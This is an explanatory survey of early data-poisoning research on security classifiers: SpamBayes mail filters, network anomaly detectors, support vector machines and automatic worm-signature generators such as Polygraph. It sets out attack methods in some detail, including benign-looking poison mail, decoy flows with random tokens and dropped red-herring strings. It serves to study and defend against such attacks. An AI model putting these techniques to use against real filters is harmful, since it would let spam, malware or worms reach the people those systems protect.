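# Early data poisoning attacks on spam filters, anomaly detectors and feature selection

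## What is a poisoning attack, and why were security systems open to it?

A poisoning attack targets a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. The attacker supplies examples that the system learns from along with all the others, so that it ends up with a rule that is wrong in a way the attacker wants. This doesn't require breaking into a computer or altering the program. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as control over part of the training data, which the attacker gains "by either inserting or modifying training samples". Papers of the 2000s called such attacks "causative", and most of these papers dealt with security systems such as spam filters, worm detectors and network monitors. These systems were open to poisoning because they retrained often and trained on whatever data arrived, though there were good reasons for both practices.

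### A mail filter that learns

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. They assumed that an organisation filters the incoming mail of all its staff and retrains the filter regularly, for example every week.

The filter learns what spam looks like from a training set, so nobody at the organisation has to write the rules. The training set is a collection of past messages, each labelled as spam or ham (legitimate mail). A learning algorithm uses it to produce a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to each new message. The organisation then checks how well the classifier works on a test set, which contains other labelled messages that were kept out of training. Without a test set, it could not tell whether the classifier had learned something general about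 spam or had only memorised its examples.

The algorithm works on features, the measured properties that stand in for the message. In SpamBayes these are words and other tokens, and the filter considers only whether each one occurs, not how often or in what order. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives two example messages: "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The first is a sales pitch and the second sounds more like advice to a shopper, but they contain the same nine words, so SpamBayes treats them as the same message. SpamBayes uses the labelled mail to compute a score for every word, high if the word appears mostly in spam and low if it appears mostly in ham, and it judges a new message by combining the scores of its words.

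Security researchers conventionally call the harmful class "positive", so a false positive is a harmless input that the system flags (ham in the spam folder), and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through (spam in the inbox). For email, false positives are much worse. A reader can quickly delete spam from the inbox but may never see a legitimate message that was filtered out, since, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the typical user reads most of the inbox and rarely if ever opens the spam folder. SpamBayes also has a third label, "unsure", for messages with mixed evidence. Too many unsure labels are nearly as bad as errors, because a filter that marked every message unsure would save the reader no time.

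Some security systems use no labels. An anomaly detector learns only what is normal, from a record of ordinary operation, and flags whatever deviates from it. Experts used to write the rules for intrusion detection by hand, and according to Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, such rules often missed new kinds of intrusion. An anomaly detector can catch these because it needs no description of the attack. As with the filter, a false alarm on ordinary traffic is called a false positive, and an intrusion that passes for ordinary traffic is a false negative. The detector depends heavily on the record containing only ordinary operation.

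### Why the filter has to keep learning

Most learning methods rely on stationarity, the assumption that future data will come from the same source and have the same statistical make-up as the training data. If this holds, a rule that makes few errors on a large enough training set will probably make few errors afterwards, but in a mail system this assumption does not hold for long.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes how spammers in the 2000s misspelled words that would identify their messages as spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began to put the whole sales pitch in an attached image, which text-based filters could not read. Filter makers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and filter makers turned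 to classifiers that used the images' visual features. Legitimate mail also changes over time, though less dramatically. A filter that is trained only once therefore gets worse, and the usual remedy was to retrain it on recent mail.

Network monitors have the same problem even without an adversary. Kloft and Laskov (2010) note in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that the profile of network traffic depends strongly on the time of day, and that the sequence of requests a computer makes to its operating system depends on which applications are running. A detector with a fixed model of normal behavior would soon flag ordinary activity as anomalous. Operators therefore update the model, in the extreme case after every data point, which is called online learning.

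Retraining needs fresh data, and security systems, unlike a program that learns to recognise handwriting, get some of it from the people they are meant to stop. Anyone who knows an employee's address can add a message to the organisation's mail, and anyone who can send packets to a network adds to the record of its traffic. Collectors of malicious software even invite such data by setting up honeypots, which are decoy machines deliberately left with known weaknesses, and training detectors on whatever infects them. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) names honeypots and web-based malware collections as places where an attacker could insert training data. A honeypot probably can't avoid this risk, because it has to accept data from attackers to be useful.

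Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can get some examples into the training data, which they called the contamination assumption, and described how this could happen with the weekly mail filter. If the organisation retrains on all the mail it receives, everything the attacker sends goes in. If someone labels the training messages by hand, the attacker's messages still go in, correctly labelled as spam. If the organisation retrains only on messages that the filter got wrong, the attacker may be able to write messages that the current filter gets wrong. They left out the case of an administrator who inspects the training mail and removes anything odd, on the ground that attackers could adapt to such checks and the argument would turn into a separate arms race. That is a fair way to limit a paper, but it means that the case for the assumption is strongest when nobody inspects the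 training mail.

Often nobody checked the new training data, because labelling mail by hand is expensive. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, a conference paper on spam in blogs, proposed a classifier that detects its own decline and retrains itself without manual work. Anomaly detectors usually took in new data, as Kloft and Laskov put it, "without any verification". Defenders could not simply stop retraining, which Biggio and Roli's survey describes as a defence because it lets a system catch up with attacks that have already happened. But each retraining also gave an attacker a chance to influence what the filter learned, and Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that an attacker who changed a continuously learning system slowly might be difficult to notice.

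### Poisoning and evasion

Suppose the seller of watches wants to get the pitch past the organisation's filter. The usual method is evasion, which means disguising the message. The spammer writes "w4tch" for "watch" and adds a paragraph of innocent words about meetings and deadlines. If the disguise works, this message gets through, but the filter is unchanged and will still stop the undisguised version. Early papers called such attacks "exploratory", because the attacker searches a finished classifier for existing weak spots and exploits them.

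A poisoner starts earlier, before the filter is retrained. In the scenario of Barreno and colleagues, the spammer first sends the harmless-looking sentence about watching what you buy. It advertises nothing, so it passes as ham and enters the training set with that label at the next retraining. Enough such messages will lower the spam scores of "watch", "buy" and "now". The spammer then sends the real pitch undisguised, and the filter lets it through.

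The poison has no effect until the organisation retrains its filter, so a spam campaign that starts before then fails. It is also harder to prepare the filter for a pitch containing a notorious word such as "Viagra", because the filter already has a great deal of evidence against that word. But poisoning changes the filter itself, which evasion cannot do. In the running example, the organisation trains one filter on everybody's mail, so messages to one employee can affect what reaches all of them. The poisoned filter also makes mistakes on messages that nobody has tampered with. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) accordingly defines poisoning as an attack in which the attacker may corrupt the training data but the test data stay clean.

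Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, doubted the weakest step in the watch seller's plan, which is getting spam labeled as ham. The employees have no reason to sabotage their own filter, and tricking them into filing spam as ham is not easy. Getting them to mark a strange message as spam is much easier. The Berkeley group that developed the SpamBayes attacks, several of whom also wrote the 2011 paper, therefore concentrated on poison that is labeled as spam and causes the filter to block legitimate mail. An attacker poisoning an anomaly detector does not face this difficulty, because the training data has no labels.

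### Adding data and altering data

In most of the early attacks, the poisoner only had to add new training data, not break into the database and change existing records. Kloft and Laskov describe this in terms of file permissions, with the attacker having "append" permission on the training data but not "write" permission. They have in mind a web application, where the operator can reasonably assume that the stored data is secure but cannot easily stop outsiders from sending requests. Biggio and colleagues likewise argue that poisoning matters in practice because an attacker can rarely reach an existing training database but may well be able to provide new data for it.

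An attacker who can only add training examples has limited power. The attacker cannot delete the honest examples and has to outweigh them, so a natural measure of an attack is how many messages it takes. The attacker also doesn't control everything about an added example. Nelson and colleagues allowed their attacker to write any message body but not to choose the headers, the technical lines that mail servers attach along the way, and they assumed that every attack message would be labeled "spam". Malware from a honeypot may get its label from an anti-virus program. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) point out in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* that the attacker then has to build each sample so that the program gives it the expected label.

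In traffic monitoring, an attacker can alter existing training examples just by adding traffic to the network. In the network-wide detector that Huang and colleagues discuss, each training example is the amount of traffic on every link of the network during one time slot. An attacker cannot add a time slot, but can send extra traffic during existing ones, which changes records to which everyone else on the network also contributes. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish an insertion model, in which the attacker creates a few entire examples, from an alteration model, in which the attacker may change many examples but each only to a limited degree. They place the traffic attacker under the alteration model, but assume that this attacker can only send more traffic and cannot delay or discard anyone else's.

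In some systems, attackers did have write access to the training data. Xiao and colleagues point to collaborative spam filtering, where a provider retrains on mail that its users have labelled. An attacker who opens an account controls an inbox that forms part of the training data, and can manipulate its messages at will. Huang and colleagues make a similar exception for web-based mail services, where many users may be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose. Their conclusion that wrong "ham" labels are hard to obtain applies to a firm or a private person, but not to a service that anyone can join.

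### From learning theory to feature selection

Theorists studied poisoning attacks before there were systems to attack. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical framework for when a learner can be expected to find an approximately correct rule from examples. Michael Kearns and Ming Li used it to study what happens if an adversary chooses some of the training errors. Barreno and colleagues called this the earliest theoretical work they knew of on learning in the presence of an adversary. Related papers followed through the 1990s. Kloft and Laskov, looking back in 2010, thought the results had little connection with the learning algorithms then in use.

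Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how to evade spam filters by altering messages, and they place the earliest poisoning attacks between 2006 and 2010. The first targets were programs that generate signatures, the patterns used to detect worms on a network. In 2006 Newsome and colleagues attacked one such program, Polygraph, with misleading features, and Perdisci and colleagues added crafted noise to the traffic these programs learn from. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) traces its own line of research to this work. In March 2006 Barreno and colleagues published the first taxonomy of attacks on learning systems.

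The attack on SpamBayes followed in 2008. Work on traffic detectors appeared between 2008 and 2012. Rubinstein and colleagues distorted a network-wide monitor with chaff, extra traffic that an attacker sends only to mislead the detector. Kloft and Laskov analysed how far an attacker could shift a simpler detector's model of normal data. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. They computed the damaging example, whereas earlier attackers had mostly designed theirs by hand. In 2015 Xiao and colleagues applied poisoning to feature selection, the step in which a designer or an algorithm chooses which properties of the data the classifier will use.

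## How did early researchers define the attacker and a secure learner?

Researchers had already attacked particular spam filters and intrusion detectors when Marco Barreno and his colleagues at Berkeley set out, in 2006, to describe the range of possible attacks. In the expanded 2010 version of that work, they used "secure learning" to mean that an algorithm performs well under adversarial conditions. They needed to specify those conditions, so they borrowed two concepts from computer security. A security goal is a requirement whose violation compromises something valuable, and a threat model is a profile of the attackers, covering what they want and what they can do.

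Early researchers set two security goals for a classifier. The integrity goal is to keep attackers away from whatever the classifier protects. A virus author who wants a virus to get past the scanner threatens this goal. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation, as a merchant might try to do by getting a competitor's customers blocked as intruders.

### Eight classes of attack on a mail filter

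Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes. Influence is whether the attacker can change the training data (causative, now called poisoning) or not (exploratory). Security violation is which goal the attack defeats, integrity or availability. They treated specificity as a spectrum from targeted attacks, aimed at one or a few particular messages, to indiscriminate ones, aimed at a broad class. The axes are independent, so there are at least eight classes of attack, which they illustrated with a mail filter.

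| | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass any one of many spam variants | Train the filter to block legitimate mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one particular spam message | Flood one person's inbox with unwanted replies |
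| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise many spam messages and see which get through | Flood the inboxes of a whole organisation |

The watch seller who prepares the filter with a harmless sentence belongs in the top left cell if the seller has only one pitch to send. A seller with many versions of the pitch has an easier task, because the filter only has to miss one. Disguising messages, as in the lower left cells, has its own drawbacks. The spammer may not find out whether a message arrived, a heavily disguised pitch sells fewer watches, and trying hundreds of disguises may attract attention through volume alone.

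The lower right cells cover an unusual kind of attack, which disrupts a service without influencing training. In Barreno and colleagues' example, the attacker sends out a huge spam campaign with the victim's address as the sender. The victim then receives so many error messages, out-of-office notices and angry replies that they can no longer find their real mail. None of these messages is spam, so the filter may have made no mistakes. Barreno and colleagues say that such attacks on the learning component are uncommon, and suspect that an attacker who wants to disrupt a service but cannot influence training has better options. Biggio and Roli left the corresponding cell empty in a similar table years later.

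The axis of security violation changed between the two versions. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable. By 2010, they associated availability mainly with false positives and integrity with false negatives. The later version is easier to measure, but it classifies attacks by the errors they cause rather than by the attacker's goal. For example, a spammer may cause a filter to block legitimate mail so that annoyed users switch it off and see the advertisements again. This is an availability attack under the later version, even though its purpose is to get spam delivered.

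### The game between attacker and defender

The 2010 paper also describes each attack as a game. The influence axis determines who chooses what and in which order, while the other two axes determine the costs. A poisoning game goes like this:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures. One, *A*ₜ, determines the distribution of the training data, and the other, *A*ₑ, determines the distribution of the data that the finished classifier will face.
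3. Training examples *X* arrive from the first distribution, and the learning procedure turns them into a classifier, *f* = *H*(*X*).
4. *A*ₑ produces the second distribution, using whatever the attacker knows of *X* and *f*, and a set of new examples *E* arrives from it.
5. The cost is the sum of *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*) over all examples in *E*, where *x* is the example, *f*(*x*) the classifier's answer and *y* the true label.

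In the watch seller's case, *H* is SpamBayes's method of computing word scores, *A*ₜ is adding the harmless sentences to the mail, and *A*ₑ is sending the real pitch. An evasion game is the same except that the attacker has no *A*ₜ and the training distribution is fixed. The function *C* assigns a high cost to missed spam in an integrity attack and to blocked legitimate mail in an availability attack. The cost is concentrated on a few messages in a targeted attack and spread widely in an indiscriminate one. Barreno and colleagues assumed for simplicity that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker by a similar amount, though they thought their arguments would hold without this assumption.

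In this notation, stationarity means that the two distributions are identical. The attacker uses its procedures to make them differ, and Barreno and colleagues regard learning when stationarity fails as the central problem of the field.

The order of moves matters. Here the defender commits to a learning procedure and the attacker responds. In Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model of evasion, the attacker finds the best disguise against the original filter, but the defender has already adjusted the filter to expect that disguise. Barreno and colleagues point out that if the attacker disguises nothing, the adjusted filter misclassifies some messages that the original would have classified correctly.

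A repeated game is the natural model for a filter that retrains every week. Both players know everything that happened in earlier rounds and try to keep their total loss low. Barreno and colleagues did not work out the best strategy for either side of the mail game. The game was useful mainly for making people state their assumptions, especially how much of *X* and *f* the attacker can see.

### Why the attacker knows the algorithm

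Early researchers assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm. The 2006 paper calls this standard practice in security. Kloft and Laskov justify it with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that the strength of a security device must not depend on keeping secret how it works. Attackers often find out which algorithm is used anyway. SpamBayes, for example, was open source, so anyone could read its code. An attacker can also send test inputs and watch the answers. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a few well-chosen test inputs may be enough for someone who knows which algorithm is running, while someone who doesn't may have to search the whole space of possible inputs.

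Cryptographers keep only the key secret. The nearest equivalents in a learning system are the training data and the trained model, and Kloft and Laskov treated neither as secret. They argue that an attacker who can listen to the protected application's traffic sees roughly the same harmless data as the detector and can derive roughly the same model from it. They therefore assumed that the attacker knows the model exactly at every moment of the attack. This assumption is reasonable for an eavesdropper on a network but harder to defend for email, because an outsider cannot normally read an organisation's mail.

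In their 2012 paper on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the training data, though they acknowledged that this was generally unrealistic. They argued that a real attacker could use surrogate data from the same source, and that the assumption yields a worst-case analysis. Biggio and Roli later distinguished attackers with perfect knowledge, who have the training data, the features, the algorithm and the trained parameters, from attackers with limited knowledge. An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, collects surrogate data, trains a substitute classifier on it and prepares the attack against the substitute. Biggio and Roli were sceptical of later papers that claimed attacks with no knowledge at all. Someone attacking a malware detector must at least know what sort of properties it examines,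 since changes to anything else have no effect on its decisions.

Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they preferred to err by overestimating the attacker. A filter that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand the same attack from somebody who knows less. A failure is less informative, because a real attacker may not be able to carry out the same attack. Many of the early papers reported failures.

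### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

The eight classes help to describe an attack, but a designer choosing between two filters needs to simulate attacks. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) proposed a procedure for this in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, which first appeared in a journal in 2014. They assume that the attacker acts rationally, describe the attacker under three headings, and derive the best attack from that description.

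The goal is a quantity the attacker tries to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through. It combines the violation and specificity axes of the Berkeley taxonomy, with privacy added as a possible violation. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained classifier's parameters and any feedback the attacker can get from it. Capability covers whether the attacker can reach the training data, how many examples of each class they control, and which features they can change and by how much. It excludes changes that would make the attack useless, such as a disguise that stops malware from working. The strategy is the manipulation of the data that best serves the goal within these limits.

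To run the simulation, the designer needs data as it would look under attack. Biggio and colleagues treat the examples of each class *Y* as a mixture of tampered and untouched ones:

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = true) · p(A = true | Y) + p(X | Y, A = false) · p(A = false | Y)

*X* stands for the features of an example, and *A* records whether the attacker has manipulated it. Unmanipulated examples follow the distribution of the original data, while manipulated ones come from the simulated attack. The designer builds training and test sets this way, gradually increases the strength of the attack and plots the classifier's performance against it. By this definition, a classifier is secure if its performance falls slowly as the attack gets stronger.

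They first tested it on evasion, using eight spam filters trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000. The filters combined two learning methods with four vocabularies of between 1,000 and 20,000 words. Each filter gave every word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a message and compared the sum with a threshold. The simulated spammer knew the weights and could insert or misspell a limited number of words per message, so the best strategy was to start with the words that had the largest weights. Without an attack the eight filters performed about equally well, so an ordinary test would have given the designer no reason to prefer one of them. Under attack, all eight let every spam message through once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words, but a logistic regression filter with 20,000 words performed better than the rest at every level of attack.

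Another of their examples concerns poisoning. An anomaly detector learned from 20,000 packets of normal web traffic, each represented only by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in it. The simulated attacker added training examples with the same byte counts as real intrusions. Such packets would be easy to make, because shuffling an intrusion's bytes makes it harmless without changing the counts. The designer had to choose a setting, γ, that controls how closely the detector's model follows individual training examples. Without poison, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01. When poison made up about 1% of the final training set, γ = 0.5 was already doing worse, whereas performance at γ = 0.01 hardly changed until the poison passed 30%. At γ = 0.5, the detector treated anything very similar to a training packet as normal. This included the attacker's packets, so real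 intrusions with the same byte counts also passed as normal.

The experiment gives convincing evidence about the choice of γ but less about the danger from a real attacker, because the poison copied the same intrusions that the test contained. Biggio and colleagues describe this as the attacker's best case.

### Can experiments show that a learner is secure?

Kloft and Laskov thought that no experiment could. Security, they argue, deals with events that "only potentially may happen", whereas an experiment measures what happens on average. However many attacks a detector has survived, the next attacker may come up with a better one. They concluded that a theoretical analysis was indispensable, and used a method of four steps that they had published in 2009:

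1. Formalise the learning process and the attack. This includes where the data come from, what each side tries to optimise, what the attacker knows and which data the attacker can manipulate.
2. Specify the attacker's constraints, for example the share of traffic under the attacker's control, or the number of false alarms that the attack may cause before somebody notices.
3. Find the optimal attack under these constraints, either by proof or by numerical optimisation. It may be optimal for a single step or over a long series of steps.
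4. Bound what the attacker can gain from it. The result may be a probability of success, the number of attempts required, or the distance by which the attacker can shift the learned model.

A learner is secure in this sense if someone has proved that even the best attack gains little. This guarantee is much stronger than a slowly falling curve, but also narrower. Kloft and Laskov did not expect a useful analysis to cover every attack in all circumstances, so they recommended studying specific attacks on specific algorithms. The outcome also depends on the first two steps. They found that the same simple detector is hard to poison if it keeps all its past data, but easy to poison if it keeps only a fixed number of data points and the attacker faces no further constraints.

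Biggio and Roli recount an episode, involving Laskov himself, that supports this distrust of experiments. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files against a support vector machine with a nonlinear decision rule. They had no rigorous explanation but suspected that the nonlinear rule was too hard to invert. Biggio and colleagues then showed that an attacker could evade such classifiers by following the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov used that attack and found that PDF detectors of this kind were vulnerable. The low success rate in the original experiment reflected the weakness of one attack, which Biggio and Roli say suited linear classifiers, rather than the strength of the detector.

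The group at Cagliari nevertheless continued to rely on simulation. Biggio, Fumera and Roli concede that their results depend on the data used, but reply that a proof requires a complete mathematical model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very difficult to obtain for a real application. A simulation can show that a system is insecure and help a designer choose between two systems, as with γ. Only a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, and only for attackers who fit its assumptions.

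### Berkeley, Cagliari and Tübingen

A small number of people did much of this work. Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar worked at Berkeley with Barreno and Blaine Nelson. Fabio Roli headed the pattern recognition group at the University of Cagliari in Sardinia, and Pavel Laskov was at the University of Tübingen in Germany. In 2007 Laskov and Richard Lippmann edited a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They also edited the special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* in which the expanded Berkeley taxonomy appeared in 2010.

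Researchers in the field met regularly at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Laskov and Kloft presented their four steps there in 2009. Huang and colleagues developed a talk from the 2010 workshop into a paper that introduced adversarial machine learning as "an emerging field of study". In 2012 Joseph, Tygar, Laskov and Roli were the editors for a workshop on machine-learning methods for computer security at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science.

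Researchers also moved between the groups. Nelson had gone from Berkeley to Tübingen by 2011, and Battista Biggio of Cagliari spent six months there that year, working on contaminated training data. In 2012 the two published an attack on support vector machines with Laskov. These ties help explain why the papers share so much vocabulary. They also mean that many of the people who defined the attacker later carried out the attacks in experiments.

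Biggio and Roli complained that many later researchers did not know this work. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues attracted wide attention by showing that imperceptible changes to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it. They called such images adversarial examples, and a growing number of papers then treated 2014 as the beginning of the field. Biggio and Roli call this the "primary misconception" about the field. They point to the spam-filter work of 2004 and to their own gradient attack of 2013, which already worked on neural networks and on images of handwritten digits. In their view, deep learning researchers later rediscovered older results. For example, an attack prepared on a substitute classifier defeated distillation, a defence for deep networks. This was essentially the limited-knowledge attack that the Cagliari group had described before.

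Biggio and Roli are arguing for their own priority here, but the publication dates show that they are right about when the field began. They also acknowledge that the two lines of work had different origins. The security researchers wanted to know how someone could evade a detector. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, and were surprised to find that changes too small to see could alter a network's answer. The older work's lead is even clearer for poisoning, since Biggio and Roli could report only preliminary attempts on deep networks by the time of their survey.

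### Which terms lasted, and what the scheme left out

Biggio and Roli observed that "poisoning" and "evasion" have largely replaced "causative" and "exploratory", and NIST's 2025 definition also uses the term "data poisoning". "Evasion" is narrower than "exploratory". In 2006 an exploratory attack included any attempt to discover information about the learner, for example by probing it. Biggio and Roli reserve "evasion" for disguised inputs and classify the theft of a model or of private data as a privacy violation. They kept "integrity" and "availability" as the other two kinds of violation. The 2010 taxonomy had no privacy category, although the 2010 paper suggested measuring how much information a learning system leaks.

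Other terms became ambiguous. Barreno and colleagues limited themselves to two classes, harmful and harmless, so each message could be misclassified in only one way. A traffic-sign classifier can mistake a stop sign for many other signs, and an attacker may want it to see a speed limit in particular or may accept any mistake. Biggio and Roli call these specific and generic errors. Some authors had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for this distinction, although in the older scheme those words describe which inputs the attacker cares about. "Red herring" also has two meanings, since Barreno and colleagues use it for a poisoning attack that lets worms through, while Kloft and Laskov use it for junk data that sets off false alarms in a detector that has already been trained.

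The Berkeley taxonomy also defined poisoning as an attack through the training data. By the time of Biggio and Roli's survey, researchers had shown that an attacker could tamper with a finished neural network and publish it for others to build into their products. The network behaves normally until it receives an input the attacker has prepared. Biggio and Roli classify this as poisoning that violates integrity. That fits the effect but stretches the original definition, because the attacker may never touch the victim's training data.

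None of these schemes indicates how likely an attack is. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues listed the calculation of risk from an attack's probability and the damage it would do as an open problem. The game and the Cagliari model assume a rational attacker with a known objective, but an attacker who is lazy, badly informed or after something else may behave quite differently. Biggio and Roli raised this objection to later game-theoretic defences. They wrote that attacks on learning systems are not a board game with fixed rules, and suggested observing real attackers to check whether they behave as the models assume.

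## How could an attacker corrupt automatically generated worm signatures?

A worm is a program that breaks into a computer through a software flaw and then uses that computer to break into others. A worm signature is a pattern of bytes that occurs in the worm's traffic and hardly anywhere else, so a filter at the edge of a network can block any connection that contains it. In the early 2000s, experts wrote signatures by hand hours or days after an outbreak began, which was too slow. Kim and Karp (2004), in *Autograph*, cited simulations in which defenders had to act before 5% of the vulnerable machines were infected to have any hope of saving half of them. Researchers therefore built programs that learned signatures from traffic. Within two years, some of these researchers and others had worked out how a worm could mislead those programs.

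### How Autograph and Polygraph learned signatures

Kim and Karp's system, Autograph, finds suspicious traffic by counting failed connections, because a worm that looks for victims at random tries many addresses where no machine answers. Once an outside computer has failed to reach more than a set number of internal addresses, Autograph puts everything that computer sends into a suspicious pool. Autograph then cuts each flow (the data sent over one connection) into blocks and counts how many suspicious flows contain each block. The most common block becomes a signature. Autograph removes the flows that match it and repeats the process until the signatures cover a chosen share of the pool.

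Kim and Karp tried this on 24 hours of web traffic at a research institute. About 5% of the flows in the suspicious pool were harmless, but with suitable settings the signatures caught every worm and flagged no harmless traffic. However, they tested the signatures on the same day's traffic that produced them, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

Autograph needs one fairly long string that every copy of the worm contains. A polymorphic worm encrypts itself differently for each victim and may have no such string. In 2005 Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Polygraph*, pointed out that such a worm still cannot change everything, because it has to trigger a particular flaw. One attack on the Apache web server, for example, needs the words "GET" and "HTTP/1.1", the word "Host:" twice, and a few bytes of a memory address. Harmless requests contain each of these strings, but seldom all of them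 together. Polygraph looks for such short strings, called tokens, and combines them into three kinds of signature:

- A conjunction signature is a set of tokens, and it matches a flow that contains all of them in any order.
- A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a particular order.
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score and matches a flow if the scores of its tokens add up to more than a threshold.

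The Bayes score works much like the word scores in SpamBayes. Polygraph compares how often a token occurs in the suspicious pool with how often it occurs in an innocuous pool of ordinary traffic, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio:

score(*t*) = log [ P(*t* | suspicious) / P(*t* | innocuous) ]

Polygraph sets the threshold so that the signature flags no more than a chosen percentage of the innocuous pool.

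### Decoys in the suspicious pool

In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues had the worm send a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy goes to the same machine and looks like the worm, but lacks the strings that trigger the flaw. A collector like Autograph's stores everything that a scanning computer sends, and a honeypot stores everything it receives, so the decoy ends up in the suspicious pool with the worm. The attacker only needs to be able to send traffic.

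A single stray flow would ruin a simple conjunction signature, because the worm's essential tokens would no longer occur in every sample. To defend against this, Polygraph starts with each flow in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose shared tokens are rarest in the innocuous pool. Copies of the same worm should end up together, with the stray flows left out.

Perdisci and colleagues exploited Polygraph's preference for rare tokens. They copied a few random strings from each worm copy into its decoy, choosing new strings for every pair. In their simplified model, each byte of a token appears in harmless traffic with probability *p*, so *n* shared bytes appear with probability *p*ⁿ. If the random strings are longer in total than the strings the worm needs, Polygraph pairs each worm copy with its own decoy instead of with another copy. The resulting signatures consist of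 random strings that no later copy will contain.

For the Bayes signature, they looked for phrases that occur in 5% to 20% of ordinary web requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", which identifies a browser. They cut the phrase into overlapping nine-character pieces and scattered these through the decoys, so that each piece received a modest score as a separate token. A legitimate request from that browser contains the whole phrase, so the scores of all six pieces are added together. In one signature, the worm's two telltale address bytes scored 8.47 and most of the pieces scored between about 0.4 and 1.7, but there were far more pieces.

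With one decoy per worm copy, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also flagged 11.74% of the innocuous pool. Above that threshold the signature missed every copy. The operator could either let the worm in, which is an integrity violation, or block more than a tenth of ordinary requests, which is an availability violation.

Polygraph's designers reported that it tolerated a pool containing 80% noise. Perdisci and colleagues tested their attack with five worm copies and one or two decoys for each, making the pool 50% or 67% noise. They counted a run as a success only if all three kinds of signature failed.

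| Phrases in the decoys | Runs | Success with one decoy per copy | Success with two decoys per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Forwarded-For" and "Modified-Since" | 45 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| "Cache-Control" and "Range: bytes" | 20 | 20% | 85% |

With 50% noise, Polygraph's Bayes signature failed in at least 90% of runs, but a defender who used all three kinds of signature still got a working one in more than half. Perdisci and colleagues' conclusion that this much noise could defeat Polygraph most of the time is therefore true of the Bayes signature but not of the three kinds used together. They tested their own version of Polygraph, written from the published description because the original software was not available. They argued that a similar attack would defeat Nemean, another signature generator, but did not test it.

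### Red herrings

Decoys work only if the collector can't tell them from the worm. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song noted in 2006 that some collectors can, because they run the vulnerable program and check whether incoming data takes control of it. These collectors discard decoys, which don't take control of the program. The researchers found that even if every sample in the suspicious pool was a copy of the worm, an attacker could still defeat their own system by choosing what else the worm contained.

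Suppose a worm needs the string X to work, and its author adds three useless strings, A, B and C, to every copy. A conjunction learner cannot distinguish X from the useless strings, because all four appear in every copy.

| Signature in force | What the worm now contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X, A, B and C | X, B and C | The worm gets through |
| X, B and C | X and C | The worm gets through |
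| X and C | X | The worm gets through |
| X | X | The filter blocks the worm |

Each time the learner captures a new copy, it removes the missing string from the signature, and the worm then drops another. Three useless strings give the worm three extra rounds. Newsome and colleagues called this the dropped red herring attack. The worm has to detect when a new signature is in force, though dropping a string late does the attacker little harm.

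A second version needs no such feedback. Each copy of the worm includes each of α useless strings with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about α*p*ˢ of these strings will have occurred in every sample by chance, and the signature will require all of them. A new copy contains them all with probability *p* raised to that number, so the share of copies that get through is

*F*(*s*) = 1 − *p*^(α*p*ˢ)

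With 400 strings and *p* = 0.995, about 242 useless strings remain in the signature after 100 samples, and 70% of new copies get through. Newsome and colleagues checked the formula with a real exploit against a small web server. The exploit already contained 800 bytes of padding, which they turned into 400 two-byte strings, so the attack didn't make the worm longer. The measured miss rates agreed with the formula.

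They then simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with a learner watching 1,000 addresses. They assumed that the learner recognised every worm sample and updated all filters instantly. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 machines, about 0.5%, before a correct signature stopped it. With dropped red herrings it infected 330,000, and with the random version 305,000. At first the worm infects about a thousand machines for every sample that reaches the learner, so about 5,000 machines are infected by the time the learner has five samples, and a third of the total by the time it has 400.

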